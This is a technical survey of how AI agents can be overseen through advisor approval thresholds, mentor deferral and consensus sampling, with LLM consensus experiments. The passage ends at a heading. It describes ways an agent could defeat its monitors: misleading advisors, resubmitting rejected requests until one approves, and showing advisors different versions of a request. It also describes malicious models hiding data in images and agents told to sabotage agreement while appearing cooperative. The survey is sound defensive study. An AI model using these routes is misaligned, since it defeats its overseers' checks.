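Suppose the agent has n advisors, up to f of them faulty, and waits until it has k approvals before acting. Up to f approvals may come from faulty advisors, so the agent needs k ≥ f + 1 to be sure that at least one came from an honest advisor. If the faulty advisors send nothing, the agent may receive only n − f approvals even when every honest advisor approves, so progress requires k ≤ n − f. Some k meets both conditions if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n > 2f. The agent needs no clock because it never has to tell whether a missing reply is late or will never come.

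For a given k, safety holds with up to k − 1 faulty advisors, and progress is possible with up to n − k. The table shows three choices of k for seven advisors.

| Approvals needed (k) | Faults tolerated for safety | Faults tolerated for progress | Honest approvals behind every act if two advisors are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | At least 2 of 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | At least 3 of 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | All 5 |

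If the agent requires one more approval, it can tolerate one more faulty advisor without losing safety, but one fewer without losing progress. This is a better tradeoff than in consensus, where tolerating one more silent participant means tolerating two fewer faults without losing safety.

One honest approval is a weak safeguard, however. If two of seven advisors are faulty and k = 4, the agent may act although three of the five honest advisors object. To ensure that most honest advisors approve, the designers need k − f > (n − f)/2, or 2k > n + f. Combined with k ≤ n − f, this requires n > 3f. For n = 7 and f = 2, only k = 5 meets both conditions.

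### Answering every request

An agent that only counts approvals leaves the requester waiting if the advisors object. Suppose it also declines once it has r rejections. Both k and r must be at least f + 1, or the faulty advisors could bring about an answer by themselves. The agent can count on only n − f replies, and it is stuck if these consist of at most k − 1 approvals and at most r − 1 rejections. To exclude this, the designers need:

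k + r ≤ n − f + 1

Since k and r are each at least f + 1, this requires n > 3f. With seven advisors and one possible fault, the agent can act on five approvals (k = 5) and decline on two rejections (r = 2). At least six replies will arrive, and if fewer than five are approvals, at least two are rejections. If two of the seven advisors may be faulty, the only choice is k = r = 3.

No decision rule can avoid the bound. Suppose that two of six advisors may be faulty, and that two approve, two reject and two are silent. The silent two may be the faulty ones, so the agent has to answer without them. If it declines, it may have declined a request that every honest advisor approved, because the two that rejected may be faulty and the silent two may be honest advisors whose approvals are late. If it acts, it may have acted on a request that no honest advisor approved, because the two that approved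 may be faulty. The same argument works whenever n ≤ 3f, because the advisors can be divided into three groups of at most f.

The argument depends on honest advisors being able to disagree. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes clients that query 2f + 1 copies of a deterministic program. All correct copies give the same reply, so a client can accept the first reply that f + 1 copies send. If honest advisors always agreed, n > 2f would also be enough for the agent to return a definite no without a clock. But people usually consult several advisors because the advisors' judgements may differ.

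If delays have a known limit, the agent can wait until that limit has passed, then act if it has k approvals and decline otherwise. Any k from f + 1 to n − f works, so n > 2f is enough. n = 2f is not enough, because half the advisors may approve and half reject, and either half could be the faulty one. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) uses the same split to show that a group needs n > 2f for consensus even with signatures and known delays. If the assumed limit is too short, the agent may wrongly decline, but it will not wrongly act, because a late approval only lowers the count.

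Waiting for the time limit can be slow. Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin point out in *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems* that a single faulty server can make every read of stored data wait for a timeout, and that some internet failures last for hours. Their protocol uses 2f + t + 1 servers to tolerate f faults, and it needs no timeout as long as at most t servers fail. The same number works for advisors, because once 2f + 1 have replied, one verdict has at least f + 1 votes and the agent can answer immediately. With seven advisors and f = 2, it can do so even if two are silent, but with f = 3, a single missing reply may force it to wait.

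The database Basil (Suri-Payer, Burke and colleagues, 2021) faces a similar problem. The client that submits a transaction collects the replicas' votes and works out the result. Correct replicas may vote differently, because transactions can reach them in different orders. Each group has 5f + 1 replicas, and the client needs 3f + 1 votes to commit or f + 1 to abort. These thresholds satisfy k + r = n − f + 1 exactly.

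Basil needs more than 3f + 1 replicas because two conflicting transactions must never both commit, so any two sets of k votes must share a correct replica. This requires 2k > n + f. Since r is at least f + 1, k can be at most n − 2f, and the two conditions together give n > 5f. Two agents that share advisors would need to meet the same requirement if each wanted to empty the same account with a payment.

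### When any honest objection must stop the act

Some designers may want every honest advisor to have a veto, so that the agent never acts if even one of them objects. They may also want progress, meaning that the agent does act if all honest advisors approve, even when another advisor is faulty. No rule can guarantee both. Consider two runs with seven advisors:

- **Faulty objector:** Six honest advisors approve. The seventh is faulty and objects.
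- **Honest objector:** Six honest advisors approve. The seventh is honest and objects.

The agent receives the same messages in both runs. Progress requires it to act eventually in the run with the faulty objector, say after an hour. It would then also act after an hour in the run with the honest objector, which violates the veto. Adding advisors does not help, because they would approve in both runs.

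Signatures do not help either, since the seventh advisor signs the objection with its own key in both runs. Clocks do not help, since the objection can arrive at the same moment in both. Questioning the objector cannot reliably expose a fault, because a faulty advisor can give every answer that an honest one would give. It does not have to break the protocol. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) notes, for a related problem, that Byzantine participants can follow the protocol correctly and still prevent a valid result through their choice of inputs.

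Randomizing the decision only divides the risk of error between the two runs. Let p be the probability that the agent ever acts after receiving these messages. It wrongly acts with probability p in the run with the honest objector, and wrongly does nothing with probability 1 − p in the run with the faulty objector. These add up to 1, so under any rule the worst-case probabilities of wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing add up to at least 1.

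Suppose a wrong payment costs $1,000,000 and a wrongly blocked one costs $10,000. If the agent pays despite an objection with probability p, its expected loss is p × $1,000,000 when the payment is wrong and (1 − p) × $10,000 when it is right. The worst-case expected loss is lowest when these are equal, at p = 1/101, where it is about $9,901, compared with $10,000 for an agent that always obeys the objection. Even if both errors cost the same, randomizing can only halve the worst-case loss.

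Groups that must reach a joint verdict face the same obstacle. In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the argument for partial synchrony and give an example with three participants. The first hears from the second but not from the third. It cannot tell whether the third is faulty and silent, or whether the third is correct but slow and the second is faulty. Its decision must therefore be acceptable in both cases.

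*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* gives the corresponding condition for known delays. For any set of inputs, there must be a verdict that would still be acceptable if up to f participants were faulty and only the others' inputs counted. The veto rule does not meet this condition. If six advisors approve and one rejects, the group must reject when all seven inputs count, but it must approve if the rejecting advisor is faulty and only the other six count. By the paper's theorem, no protocol can implement the rule, even with signatures.

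Advisors can have a veto if they may crash but never lie. Every objection is then genuine, so if message delays have a known limit, the agent can act once that limit has passed without an objection. If delays have no limit, one crashed advisor is enough to cause the conflict between safety and liveness, because the agent cannot tell that advisor's silence from an objection that is still on its way.

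### Several copies of the agent

So far we have assumed that the agent is reliable. Schneider warns that a system with a single vote counter cannot tolerate that counter's failure. But if the counter is part of the client that uses the result, it fails only when the client does, so it adds no new risk.

This is less reassuring if the agent itself may misbehave, because a faulty agent can act without counting any approvals. The solution is for whatever carries out the act to check the approvals itself. For example, a bank could refuse to pay until it has received five advisors' signed approvals. In Schneider's aviation example, 2f + 1 actuators drive a wing flap, which moves in the direction most of them push.

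Designers may also run several copies of the agent so that another can continue if one crashes. Equivocation then becomes a problem, because an advisor can send different votes to different copies. A lone agent avoids this problem because nobody else acts on the advisors' votes.

Suppose two copies of an agent poll six advisors, and each copy needs four matching votes to act or decline. Two honest advisors approve, two reject, and two faulty ones tell copy 1 "approve" and copy 2 "reject", so copy 1 acts and copy 2 declines. With seven advisors, two of them faulty, and a threshold of five matching votes, the copies cannot reach opposite verdicts. Opposite verdicts would take ten votes, but five honest advisors and two that vote both ways can cast only nine. If the honest advisors are split, though, both verdicts may fall short of five votes, so the copies need a full consensus protocol to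 be sure of an answer.

The three-group argument from partially synchronous consensus shows that n > 3f is also necessary here when delays are unbounded, with or without signatures. The only difference is that the copies decide instead of groups P and R. Copy 1 receives messages only from P and Q before deciding, copy 2 receives messages only from Q and R, and Q equivocates.

The bound no longer applies if the copies' task is easier:

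- If one copy is certain to keep working, it can decide for all of them.
- If the copies only have to act or keep waiting, and never decline, n > 2f is enough. A copy that has k approvals forwards them to the others before it acts, so they eventually act too.
- If delays have a known limit and copies can only crash, they can exchange everything they have received and apply the same rule to it. Again n > 2f is enough.

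If copies can lie, they face the Byzantine generals problem themselves, so more than two thirds of them must be correct unless they can sign messages and message delays have a known limit.

The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem has a similarly narrow scope. A single reliable agent can still answer, because n − f replies always arrive and nobody else has to learn its decision. If the agent crashes and restarts with its records intact, its answer is only delayed. The theorem matters once a backup can take over the decision, because the backup cannot tell whether the agent made the payment before it stopped responding.

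Basil, a system by Suri-Payer and colleagues, shows how this problem arises in practice. A client can stall after other transactions have come to depend on its transaction, so Basil lets other clients finish it. If two clients then record different outcomes, the replicas elect a leader to decide between them. Basil needs at most f + 1 elections to reach a correct leader, but its guarantee of progress depends on partial synchrony.

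### Reading one value from many servers

The closest established theory is about stored data. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) studies clients that read and write a value held on n servers, f of which may be Byzantine. Like the agent, each client collects replies and draws its own conclusion, so the servers don't have to reach consensus. Message delays are unbounded.

| Type of data | Value the client accepts | Servers needed |
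|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | The most recent one that at least f + 1 servers report | n > 4f |
| Signed | The most recent one with a valid signature | n > 3f |
| Unsigned, and clients don't know which faults to expect | The most common one | n ≥ 5f |

These numbers are higher than the agent's n > 2f because an honest server may have missed the latest update. A client that writes a value can wait for confirmation from at most n − f servers, and a later reader can count on replies from only n − f. These two sets may share as few as n − 2f servers, of which f may be faulty, leaving n − 3f that are both honest and up to date. The reader needs f + 1 such servers, which requires n > 4f. If the data is signed, one is enough, which requires n > 3f.

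An advisor usually produces its opinion itself, so there is no update for it to miss. But if the verdict depends on a recent update, such as a revised invoice or a new list of blocked accounts, an honest advisor that has not received the update behaves like an outdated server. With seven advisors and unsigned updates, the group may then tolerate only one fault instead of three. Even with signatures, Malkhi and Reiter warn, a faulty server can hide the cancellation of a stolen key by ignoring the update, and an advisor could hide a withdrawn approval in the same way.

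Martin and colleagues reduce the requirements to 3f + 1 servers for unsigned data and 2f + 1 for signed data. In their protocol, writers do not wait for confirmation, because the network is certain to deliver every update eventually, but a writer does not know when the update is complete. If the network can lose messages, the requirements return to 4f + 1 for unsigned data and 3f + 1 for signed data.

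Malkhi and Reiter also allow for faults that are not independent. Designers list the sets of servers that might fail together, such as those that run the same software, instead of choosing a number f. For unsigned data, a solution exists if and only if no four of these sets together include every server.

For an agent that acts on approvals, the corresponding condition is that no two sets of advisors that might each fail together cover all the advisors. Suppose four of seven advisors run on one AI model and three on another, and either model might fail as a whole. These two sets cover all seven advisors, so no rule can guarantee both that an honest advisor approved each act and that the agent can make progress. With a third model, the agent can require approvals from advisors on at least two different models. One faulty model then can't cause an act by itself or block one that the others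 approve.

### Ways out

Each of these impossibility results depends on assumptions that designers can sometimes give up.

- Timeouts give up the assumption that messages may take any length of time. They prevent a silent advisor from blocking the agent, but not one that sends a false objection.
- A weaker veto gives up the requirement that one honest objection is enough. If k = n − f, any f + 1 objectors can stop the act, while f faulty ones cannot. Basil also accepts a single vote to abort if it comes with proof that a conflicting transaction has already committed. An advisor who objects that an invoice has already been paid could likewise attach the receipt.
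- Replacing advisors gives up the assumption of a fixed group. Schneider shows that a system can survive any total number of faults if operators remove faulty members and add repaired ones quickly enough. But someone must first identify the faulty members, and the two runs in the veto argument look the same to the agent.
- Reversible acts give up the assumption that an act is final. The agent could put the money in escrow for three days and take it back if a human upholds the objection. deVadoss and Artzt mention a similar approach for AI models, but add that safety-critical systems usually settle the decision first.

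### When doing nothing does harm

All these rules depend on waiting being safe, which it isn't for an agent that must decide whether to shut off a leaking gas main. If delays have a known limit, the designers can reverse the default, so that the agent shuts off the gas unless enough advisors object by a deadline. If an outage can delay every reply past the deadline, neither default is safe, because the agent has to choose before it knows whether approvals or objections are on their way. The designers must then decide in advance whether a needless shutoff or a continued leak would be worse.

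An agent's earlier actions can also make inaction harmful. Schneider gives the example of a program that crashes while it has exclusive use of a resource, so no other program can use it. His remedy is to schedule a later, automatic release as soon as a program acquires the resource. An agent that pauses a database for maintenance could similarly schedule its restart before asking for permission to continue. This works only if the maintenance has a known maximum duration, since otherwise the database may restart while the agent is still working on it.

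### Honest disagreement

The fault model divides advisors into honest and faulty ones but does not describe honest advisors who disagree. The guarantee of progress covers only requests that every honest advisor approves. If d of the n advisors honestly object and up to f others are faulty, the agent is certain to get the k approvals it needs to act only if k ≤ n − f − d. With seven advisors and a threshold of five, two honest objections mean that a single faulty advisor can prevent the agent from acting.

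Lamport and colleagues argue that neither verdict is bad when the honest votes are close. This is reasonable if all the voters are equally well informed, but one advisor may have seen something that the others missed. deVadoss and Artzt describe a self-driving car in which four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth mistakes it for a person. The car drives on, which is correct in their example. If the object were a person and only the fifth module recognized this, the votes would be the same and the car would hit the person.

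Disagreement is easier to handle when the question has a numerical answer. Schneider recommends taking the median of 2f + 1 sensor readings, because it either equals a correct reading or lies between two correct ones. Seven advisors could each name the largest payment they would allow, and the median would lie within the range of the honest answers even if three advisors were faulty. This prevents extreme results, but a lone advisor with good reason to allow nothing still could not stop the payment.

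### Advisors whom the agent can influence

The counting arguments also assume that the agent cannot affect the advisors' verdicts. deVadoss and Artzt discuss using specialized models to monitor a larger one, and they call it a key challenge to keep the monitors free from manipulation by that model.

Approval from an honest advisor provides no protection if the agent has misled that advisor. If the agent can mislead j advisors in addition to the f faulty ones, k approvals are guaranteed to include one from an advisor who is neither faulty nor misled only if k ≥ f + j + 1. If it can mislead all of them, no threshold helps. An agent that can resubmit rejected requests may not need to mislead anyone. An advisor that wrongly approves 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 63% chance of approving at least once in 100 attempts.

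An agent could also show different advisors different versions of a request and add up their approvals. Malkhi and Reiter address a similar problem, in which a faulty client sends different values to different servers. The servers in a quorum exchange the values they received before accepting an update, so no two correct servers accept different values for the same update. Basil identifies each transaction by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, so a client cannot present two versions under one identifier. If each advisor signs the hash of the exact request, the bank can refuse to combine approvals of different versions. The signatures do not help if every advisor sees the same misleading request.

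## AI methods with proved guarantees: deferring to a mentor and consensus sampling

An agent that needs approval for every action can act only as fast as its advisors respond. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that usually acts alone and asks for help less and less often. When it is unsure, it lets a mentor, who may be a human or a program that its designers trust, choose the next action. The mentor does not have to judge the agent's plans, which is an advantage because someone who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognize a plan that leads to one.

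### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know how its environment works, so it keeps a collection of world-models. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent weights each world-model by the probability that it is the true one, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

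The designers choose a level of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. The agent takes the most probable world-models in order until their combined weight exceeds β. Call this set M. For a policy π, which is a plan for choosing actions, let V(π, ν) be its expected future reward if world-model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent follows the policy with the best worst case:

choose π to maximize min { V(π, ν) : ν in M }

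Suppose an agent can pay an invoice through its usual bank or through a new payment service. In its most probable world-model, which has weight 0.90, the new service is worth 0.9 and the bank 0.6. In the next model, which has weight 0.07, the service is a fraud worth 0 and the bank is still worth 0.6. If β is 0.8, only the most probable model counts and the agent uses the new service. If β is 0.95, both models count and the agent uses the bank.

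Left to itself, such an agent would rarely try anything new, so the mentor has to do the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights. Let X be the value of following that mentor in that world, Y the agent's own worst-case value, and Z a random positive number. The agent defers to the mentor if:

X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

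If X is 0.8, Y is 0.6 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. If Y is 0, the agent cannot rule out disaster whatever it does, so it always defers. Raising β adds world-models to M, which can only lower Y, so a more cautious agent defers more often.

### What the proof guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls towards 0. Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program of limited complexity can detect, and let w be the initial weight of one particular world-model, which copies the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor has done so is at most:

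(1 − β) / w

The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, the copy and the true world-model make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights.
2. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. The copy's weight is therefore unlikely to fall as low as 1 − β.
3. While the copy's weight is above 1 − β, the copy belongs to M. Any plan that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers.

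The designers don't have to define E or even think of it, but they must choose β, and a rarer or more complicated kind of event may need extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period with the mentor in control could raise the relevant weights.

"The agent never causes E first" is a safety property, and the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. The results about value and asking are weaker because they hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to become competent or independent. The calculations are also intractable unless the collection of world-models is very simple.

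### What the mentor must do

The performance proof's only assumption about the mentor is that the agent's collection of mentor-models includes the mentor's actual behaviour. The proof therefore still applies if the mentor is bad, but the guaranteed performance is then low. The agent can also act differently from its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and heads earns twice as much as tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

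Safety depends much more on the mentor. The theorem limits only what the agent is the first to do, so if the mentor wires money to a fraudster once, the agent may do it again. We can conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if we trust the mentor never to cause it. In fault-tolerance terms, the agent has one advisor and tolerates no Byzantine faults.

It does not tolerate crash faults either. The theory assumes the mentor acts whenever the agent asks. If Y is 0 and the mentor is silent, the agent has no action it considers safe. Designers could add a default action for this case, but the proof would not cover it.

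The guarantees also assume that the agent's collection of world-models contains the true one and its doomed copies, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. Without that minimum, the agent might repeatedly have Y = 0 and never stop asking the mentor.

### Several mentors and irreversible mistakes

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a simpler one, in which the agent maximizes ordinary expected value. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that they could be as low as some large negative number, −L. Once it is used to good rewards, it believes it has little to gain and much to lose from anything unfamiliar. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over at random times so that it can learn from one or more mentors.

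Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which this agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). But the agent can take a long time to become independent. At step t, it starts a period under a mentor's control with probability t^(−1/3), and these periods slowly get longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and 26% around step one billion.

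Extra mentors improve performance but not safety. The agent learns to match the best mentor, but the guarantee no longer protects against an event once any mentor has triggered it. In terms of safety, adding mentors is like adding advisors when the agent needs only one advisor's approval to act.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, identify a weakness in how Cohen and Hutter measure performance. Cohen and Hutter's theorem compares the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent that has crashed a car can count as successful because the mentor could do no better with the wrecked car. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help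 both go to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible and no situation ever recurs exactly.

Their proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. This is not enough by itself because, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero can in general still do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even with a mentor who always knows how to avoid catastrophe. The proof therefore also relies on standard assumptions from online learning theory, such as that the agent knows in advance a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Learning is also slow when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With ten numbers, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes roughly four million times as many steps.

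An agent can keep asking its mentor questions forever even as its probability of asking falls. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a theorem about a related agent, which imitates its mentor and asks when uncertain. For this agent, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. A probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition, but still produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the total keeps growing without limit.

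### Consensus sampling

Deferring to a single mentor requires that the mentor be trustworthy. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) presents a method for using several AI models when only some of them are safe and nobody knows which. The method is meant for harms that inspection cannot reliably detect, such as a message hidden in a picture.

Suppose there are n models, and the designers assume that at least s of them are safe. Given a prompt, each model can produce an output and can also calculate how likely it was to produce any particular output. Consensus sampling runs for up to R rounds:

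1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output, y.
2. Ask every model for its probability of producing y. Let A(y) be the average of the s smallest answers and B(y) the average of all n.
3. Return y with probability A(y)/B(y). Otherwise, begin another round.

If no round returns an output, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

A round produces y with probability B(y), so it returns y with probability B(y) × A(y)/B(y) = A(y). Because A(y) averages the s smallest probabilities, it cannot exceed the average for the s safe models, whichever they are. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives the risk bound:

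risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models)

Let Z be the sum of A(y) over all possible outputs. Each round returns something with probability Z, so:

probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R

In an example with three models and three possible outputs, a, b and c, only c is unsafe. Two of the models are safe and produce a or b, each with probability 0.5. The third is adversarial and always produces c. For output a, the three probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. With s = 2, A(a) is 0.25 and B(a) is 1/3, so the system accepts output a 75% of the time. For output c, the two smallest probabilities are both 0, so the system always rejects it.

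| Models assumed safe (s) | Z | Probability of abstaining | Probability of returning c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5^R | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Setting s = 1 should protect the user even if two models are malicious, but here it means the system never answers. Setting s = 3 assumes that the adversary is safe, so the system always answers and returns c a third of the time.

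Consensus sampling generalizes the threshold rule for an agent with advisors. Suppose there are n advisors, each of which always repeats its own verdict when given the same request, and let f = n − s be the number that may be dishonest. A verdict can then pass only if at least f + 1 advisors give it, which guarantees that at least one of them is honest. Human advisors cannot take part in the general method because it uses the probability that each advisor would produce a given output. Kalai points out that a person who draws a cat cannot tell you the probability of having drawn exactly that cat.

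### When the bound is useful

The bound is useful only if safe models are very unlikely to cause the harm. Kalai notes that if attackers can trick a model into misbehaving 5% of the time, a bound of 10 times that figure gives little protection. But a safe model should have only a tiny chance of accidentally hiding a particular long message in a picture. The bound also applies to one request at a time, so the risk can add up over many requests.

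Progress depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives to that output. With three models, two of them safe, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R. If the overlap is 0.2, this bound is 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. But with 50 rounds, the bound on risk is 50 times the safe models' average risk.

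Overlap means agreement for yes-or-no decisions, but it may be tiny for long texts, since even different punctuation habits can make two models unlikely to write the same page. Possible remedies include training models towards a common style and having powerful models give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer.

No other rule can improve on both abstention and worst-case risk. To compare rules, take the largest factor by which each one can multiply the average risk of some set of s models. For consensus sampling, this factor is:

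(1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z

The rule is Pareto optimal, meaning that any different rule for the same models must abstain more often or have a larger factor. In the example with s = 2, the factor is 1 if the designers allow one round, 1.5 if they allow two, and never more than 2 however many they allow.

In one of two small experiments, the developers used random 64-bit strings, and one of three sources hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, as it should, because a random string contains any given one-bit message half the time.

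The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, while a third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, and on 23%, 10% and 0% with two, three and four rounds. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so the calculation in the table applies and predicts 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. Given the small number of prompts, the results are consistent with these predictions. But identical safe models overlap completely, so the experiment does not show how often the method would abstain with models from different developers.

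### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and is vulnerable to malicious models. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. They describe this as liveness, since a refusal does not help someone who needs a diagnosis or a working program. Consensus sampling is already live in the stricter sense used in distributed computing, because it finishes after at most R rounds. An abstention is closer to a database aborting a transaction than to a protocol stalling.

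The new method begins with the same R rounds but remembers the rejected outputs. If it has rejected all of them, it makes a forced choice:

1. Keep the outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, A(y)/B(y), up to a maximum of s.
2. For each of these, add up the n − s largest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. Return the output with the largest total.

The last two steps favour outputs to which a few models assign high probability, and those models may be the malicious ones. In the same example with s = 2 and R = 2, a round rejects c with probability 1/3 and a and b with probability 1/12 each, so it ends in rejection with probability 1/2. Both rounds end in rejection with probability 1/4. This includes a 1/36 probability that neither rejected output is c, which leaves 1/4 − 1/36 = 2/9 for runs where at least one is. In those runs, the method keeps both outputs because s is 2,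 and returns c because its largest single probability is 1, compared with 0.5 for a or b.

Reliable Consensus Sampling thus returns the unsafe output 22% of the time, although the two safe models never produce it and consensus sampling never returns it. With three rounds, Reliable Consensus Sampling still returns it roughly a tenth of the time. The rate shrinks as R grows but does not reach zero. Cui and colleagues claim in their July 2026 paper that their method eliminates abstention and keeps risk below a controllable threshold. For the procedure described here, that threshold cannot be a multiple of the safe models' risk, because that risk is zero in this example and so is any multiple of it.

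In this example, a better way to avoid abstaining is to continue with ordinary rounds until one succeeds. That takes two rounds on average and never returns c. But no method can always answer safely if the safe models do not overlap. Suppose one model always chooses a, another b and a third c, and one of the three is malicious. A system that always answers must return at least one of these outputs with probability 1/3 or more. If that output comes from the malicious model, it may be unsafe, even though the other two models have no risk. A guarantee based on the safe models' risk is therefore possible only if the system can abstain.

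Experiments on the new method used probabilities derived from three Qwen language models on collections of harmful prompts, with simulated Byzantine models added. The main measure was the "safe rate", the share of runs in which a safe model supplied the final answer. It rose from 13% to 77% on average. Abstentions count as failures in this measure, so the share of runs in which an unsafe model supplied the answer is 100% minus both the safe rate and the abstention rate.

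| Setting | Method | Safe model answered | Abstained | Unsafe model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half Byzantine | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
| Fewer than half Byzantine | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Half Byzantine | Consensus sampling | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% |
| Half Byzantine | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.49% | 0% | 18.51% |
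| Byzantine models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| Byzantine models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

The new method gives far more answers from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad answer would do. The experiments don't show whether it is, because they didn't measure whether the answers themselves were harmful, and an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

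### Running a consensus protocol among AI models

deVadoss and Artzt apply existing consensus protocols to AI models instead of proving a new guarantee. In one version of their proposal, a leading model suggests an action and the others check it, as in Castro and Liskov's PBFT. The models run in isolation from one another and choose from a common list of actions, such as "brake" or "continue", so that their votes are comparable. A supervisor can restart a model that the others frequently outvote.

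The protocol's proofs apply only if at most f models are faulty at once. deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers, but they do not prove that such models will fail separately. The proofs also require n > 3f, which does not hold for five models with two faulty ones, even though most are correct. When it does hold, the protocol ensures that the working models settle on the same action, but that action can still be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt therefore overstate what the protocol offers when they write that a correct outcome is assured as long as most of the models are correct.

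For five models with one possible fault, they suggest acting once three or four have signed off. Three is too few for consensus, because two groups of three may share only the faulty model. Restarting models that are often outvoted can also mean restarting a correct one. If one model in a self-driving car keeps recognizing pedestrians that the others miss, the supervisor would treat it as faulty.

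## Controlled experiments: language-model agents trying to agree

A consensus protocol's guarantees hold only if the correct participants follow it exactly. Language models given the rules in a prompt may not, so researchers have tested how often groups of them agree. The four main experiments run in synchronous rounds, in which messages arrive on time, so a slow network cannot explain the failures to agree.

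### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task that should be easy. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer any of them. In each round, every agent sends everyone a number with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

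A run counts as valid consensus if the agents stop in time, all honest agents hold the same number, and at least one of them started with it. The agents used Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Six hundred runs had no Byzantine agents.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
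| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

If each model had half of the runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12–20% for Qwen3-8B and 62–72% for Qwen3-14B. A few lines of ordinary code would succeed every time by having every agent adopt the lowest number sent in the first round. The agents would then all agree immediately on a number that one of them started with.

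The unwarned groups also agreed about twice as fast. But they were told in their prompt that all agents were honest, followed by "trust them!", so the difference may come from this reassurance as well as from the missing warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four Byzantine ones, running each setting 25 times. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could lie but not equivocate, because each message went to everyone. The group satisfied n > 3f with up to three Byzantine agents, but Berdoz and colleagues report that a single one was enough to make the success rate collapse. In some settings, none of the 25 runs reached consensus, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

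Most of the failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as a loss of liveness, although a 50-round limit is a deadline, and missing a deadline strictly violates a safety property. In practice, when a group failed, anyone relying on it would usually have received no answer rather than a wrong one.

Unclear instructions may have caused some of the timeouts. One rule in the honest agents' prompt requires all agents to propose the same value to win, while another line requires this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first rule literally would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent kept proposing a different value.

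The validity condition is also too strict for any protocol to guarantee if even one agent may lie. If nine agents start with nine different numbers, whichever number they choose may be the liar's. Agreement alone is still easy, because all the agents see the same list of numbers and can apply the same rule to it.

### Discarding extreme values

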